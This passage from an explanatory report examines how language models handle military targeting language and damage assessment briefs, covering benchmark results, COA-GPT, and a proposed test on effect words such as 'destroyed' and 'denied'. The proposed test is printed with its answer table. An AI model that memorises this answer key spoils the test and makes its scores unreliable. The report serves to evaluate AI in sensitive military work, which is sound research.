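| Inferred by judgment | 33.4% |

About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions, and fewer than 2 per cent were incorrect or unsupported statements. The sorting method left 28 per cent unclassified. In one crisis, the United States intervenes to protect Cuban civilians, and a good brief has to explain how protecting them would weaken the regime. A brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's vulnerabilities in one section and called for the release of evidence of killings in another, but did not connect the two.

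A damage summary could fail in the same way even if every sentence in it were true. It might give a repair time of ten days on one page and a mission length of twenty days on another, without mentioning that the radar could be working again halfway through the mission.

The briefs also contained an average of three to five errors each from a list the experts had drawn up in advance. One such error is treating an unconfirmed report as fact. In a damage summary, that would turn "possible destroyed" into "destroyed".

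Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of five models from low to high helped little. No model's score changed by more than 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, and some scores rose while others fell.

It isn't clear how well people would do. Four trained planners graded a sample of the models' briefs, but none wrote a brief, so there is no human score to compare with 62 per cent. The planners also agreed with each other only moderately, splitting two against two on 26 of 190 decisions.

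### What separates the two kinds of score

Most of the drop from 95 per cent to 33 per cent occurs even when no inference is necessary. In MA-Bench, newer models passed only 58 per cent of the requirements when one document stated the answer outright.

A multiple-choice question identifies the topic and lists the right answer among the options, whereas a model writing a brief has to decide which facts to mention, with more than a hundred requirements to meet and a limit of 3,000 words. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the word limit, the average score rose by about 0.10, so the models had been leaving out some things they could have included.

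The fall from 58 to 33 per cent is better evidence about inference, because the models, documents and grader were the same. But a model that is short of space may drop its inferences first, so an inference missing from the brief does not prove that the model could not make it.

When a model is used to assess strikes, a direct question such as "Could this radar be working again before the mission ends?" is more useful than "Summarize the damage," because it points the model to the facts that matter instead of relying on the model to bring them up.

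### No direct test of the effect words

None of these three benchmarks directly tests whether a model can apply "destroy", "neutralize" or "disrupt" to a case, and no public benchmark appears to. A restricted one might, and Park and colleagues mention two. JointStaffBench covers knowledge of the American Joint Staff and is open only to eligible government and allied personnel. The other is an Army test suite that its developers keep private to prevent models from training on it.

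In one early planning system, a language model produced plans from an effect word that nobody had defined for it. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) used GPT-4 models to plan a battle in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The mission was to cross a river, "destroy all hostile forces" and seize an objective. The prompt included doctrine excerpts on forms of manoeuvre and types of offensive and defensive task, but no definition of "destroy".

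Goecks and Waytowich scored the plans on their results in the game, giving points for crossings and enemy losses, as in the riverbed simulation. The text-only version beat earlier AI methods on average. After two rounds of human comments, the best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert.

These were good results for 2024, but they are no evidence that the model interpreted "destroy" correctly. It could give only two commands, to attack a particular unit or to move somewhere while attacking anything on the way. It could not order suppression instead of destruction, so almost any reading of the word would have led to similar orders.

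### A test with one fact changed

A better test would keep one report almost constant and change a single fact that ought to change the answer. Suppose every version contains the following:

- The target is the power supply of an air defence radar site, and its function is to provide all the radar's electricity.
- On 1 June a cyber operation makes the main generator run too fast until it breaks apart. Analysts rate the generator "confirmed destroyed".
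- The enemy needs 10 to 14 days to install a replacement, which will produce no power until the work is finished.
- The conflict will last at least another six months.

In the basic version, the mission lasts seven days from the attack, the site has no other source of power, and the staff follows the U.S. Army's 2023 targeting manual. For that manual, the test uses the mission reading of "permanent", which counts a loss as permanent if no function can return before the mission ends.

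The model has to choose the word that describes the effect on the *power supply*. The options are "destroyed", "degraded", "denied", "disrupted", "none of these", and "impossible to tell".

| Only change from the basic version | Correct answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Destroyed | All power is lost, and the shortest repair outlasts the mission |
| The mission lasts 20 days | Denied | All power is lost, but it returns before the mission ends |
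| A backup generator is running and can power the whole radar for a month | None of these | The radar still has all the electricity it needs |
| The report does not mention whether there is a backup | Impossible to tell | The radar may or may not have power |
| The staff follows the 2018 joint cyberspace doctrine | Disrupted | The loss is complete but not irreparable within the conflict |

Every version includes the phrase "confirmed destroyed" as a trap. The phrase is true of the generator, but a model that copies it into every answer will get four of the five wrong. A model should pass only if it gets all five right, which random guessing among six options would achieve about once in 7,776 attempts.

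The same facts could also be spread across a more realistic set of documents, with the mission length in the order and the repair estimate in an intelligence annex. A model that passes on one page but fails on the full set has trouble finding or combining facts, though it may understand the definitions. In a third form of the test, the model would write a damage summary without being told to choose an effect word, and graders would check whether it mentioned the backup generator. Comparing these results with those from the direct question would measure how often the model omits the generator when it isn't asked directly.

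Officers should take the test too. If they disagree about the cyberspace version, the cause is at least partly the manuals, and it would be unfair to grade the model against a single answer. The test is also easier than real staff work because it supplies a meaning for "permanent", whereas on a staff someone has to notice that the manual does not define the word.

### What would help

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents for relevant passages and adding them to the model's prompt. It would help most with the cyberspace version of the test, because the model could read the definition instead of relying on its training. Park and colleagues found that retrieval raised Qwen3-8B's multiple-choice score from 77.3 to 80.9 per cent. The gain would probably be larger in ordinary use, because they removed the passages the test questions were based on from the search index to avoid leaking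 the answers.

A search for "disrupt" might return both the Army's definition and the cyberspace one. Both are genuine, so the model still has to identify which manual governs the order. Retrieval also can't find a repair estimate that no analyst has made.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on specialized text, did more for the small models. Salute-LLM scored 86.0 per cent, ahead of the general model with retrieval. GPT-5 still did better than either, which suggests that general ability can outweigh special training. (GPT-5 also helped select the questions, which may have favoured it.)

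Training also fixes a model's knowledge at a particular date. When Park and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B about remarks by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it replied that the relevant official was instead the previous secretary, Lloyd Austin. A model trained on old manuals could likewise give an outdated definition of "degrade", which the Army has redefined since 2010.

Fine-tuning could do more to stop a model from confusing one manual's definitions with another's. Park and colleagues trained their model on pairs of answers in which the worse answer had a deliberate flaw, such as a confusion between procedures. Developers could build similar pairs in which the worse answer uses the wrong manual's definition, as long as every question names the manual that applies.

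Required fields are the best remedy for omissions. If a program must enter the function, the level and period of loss, the repair estimate, the objective and the governing manual before it can report "destroyed", a missing fact leaves a visible blank. Headings alone are not enough. The MA-Bench prompt listed twelve topics that every brief had to cover, but the models still left out much of what belonged under them.

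Like an analyst's record, the form has to accept "unknown". It should also require a source for each entry, although an entry can cite the right source and still leave out the fact, which a check of the citations alone would miss. One of the Claude Opus 5 briefs cited the same paragraph three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners", when the paragraph named seven governments.

The field that names the manual matters most in coalitions. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, argues that Australian commanders in practice work to whatever standard a partner has built into its targeting tool. The article is about how commanders should authorize strikes, but definitions could spread in the same way. A tool built on one manual might report a radar as "disrupted" to an officer trained on another. The article proposes that operators read out a recommendation's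 confidence score, the model that produced it and the origin of its data before the commander approves a strike, and they could name the manual too in a few more words.

### The 2026 revision of American doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets, according to internal documents that Bloomberg saw (Amoussou, 2026, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*). This does not necessarily mean that AI will also have a larger role in judging whether a strike achieved its effect.

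The doctrine is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it changes the definitions of effects. If it does, models trained only on public manuals will give outdated answers, and public tests will mark those answers as correct. A model on a military network could retrieve the current text, but outside researchers could not test how well it applies definitions they are not allowed to read.
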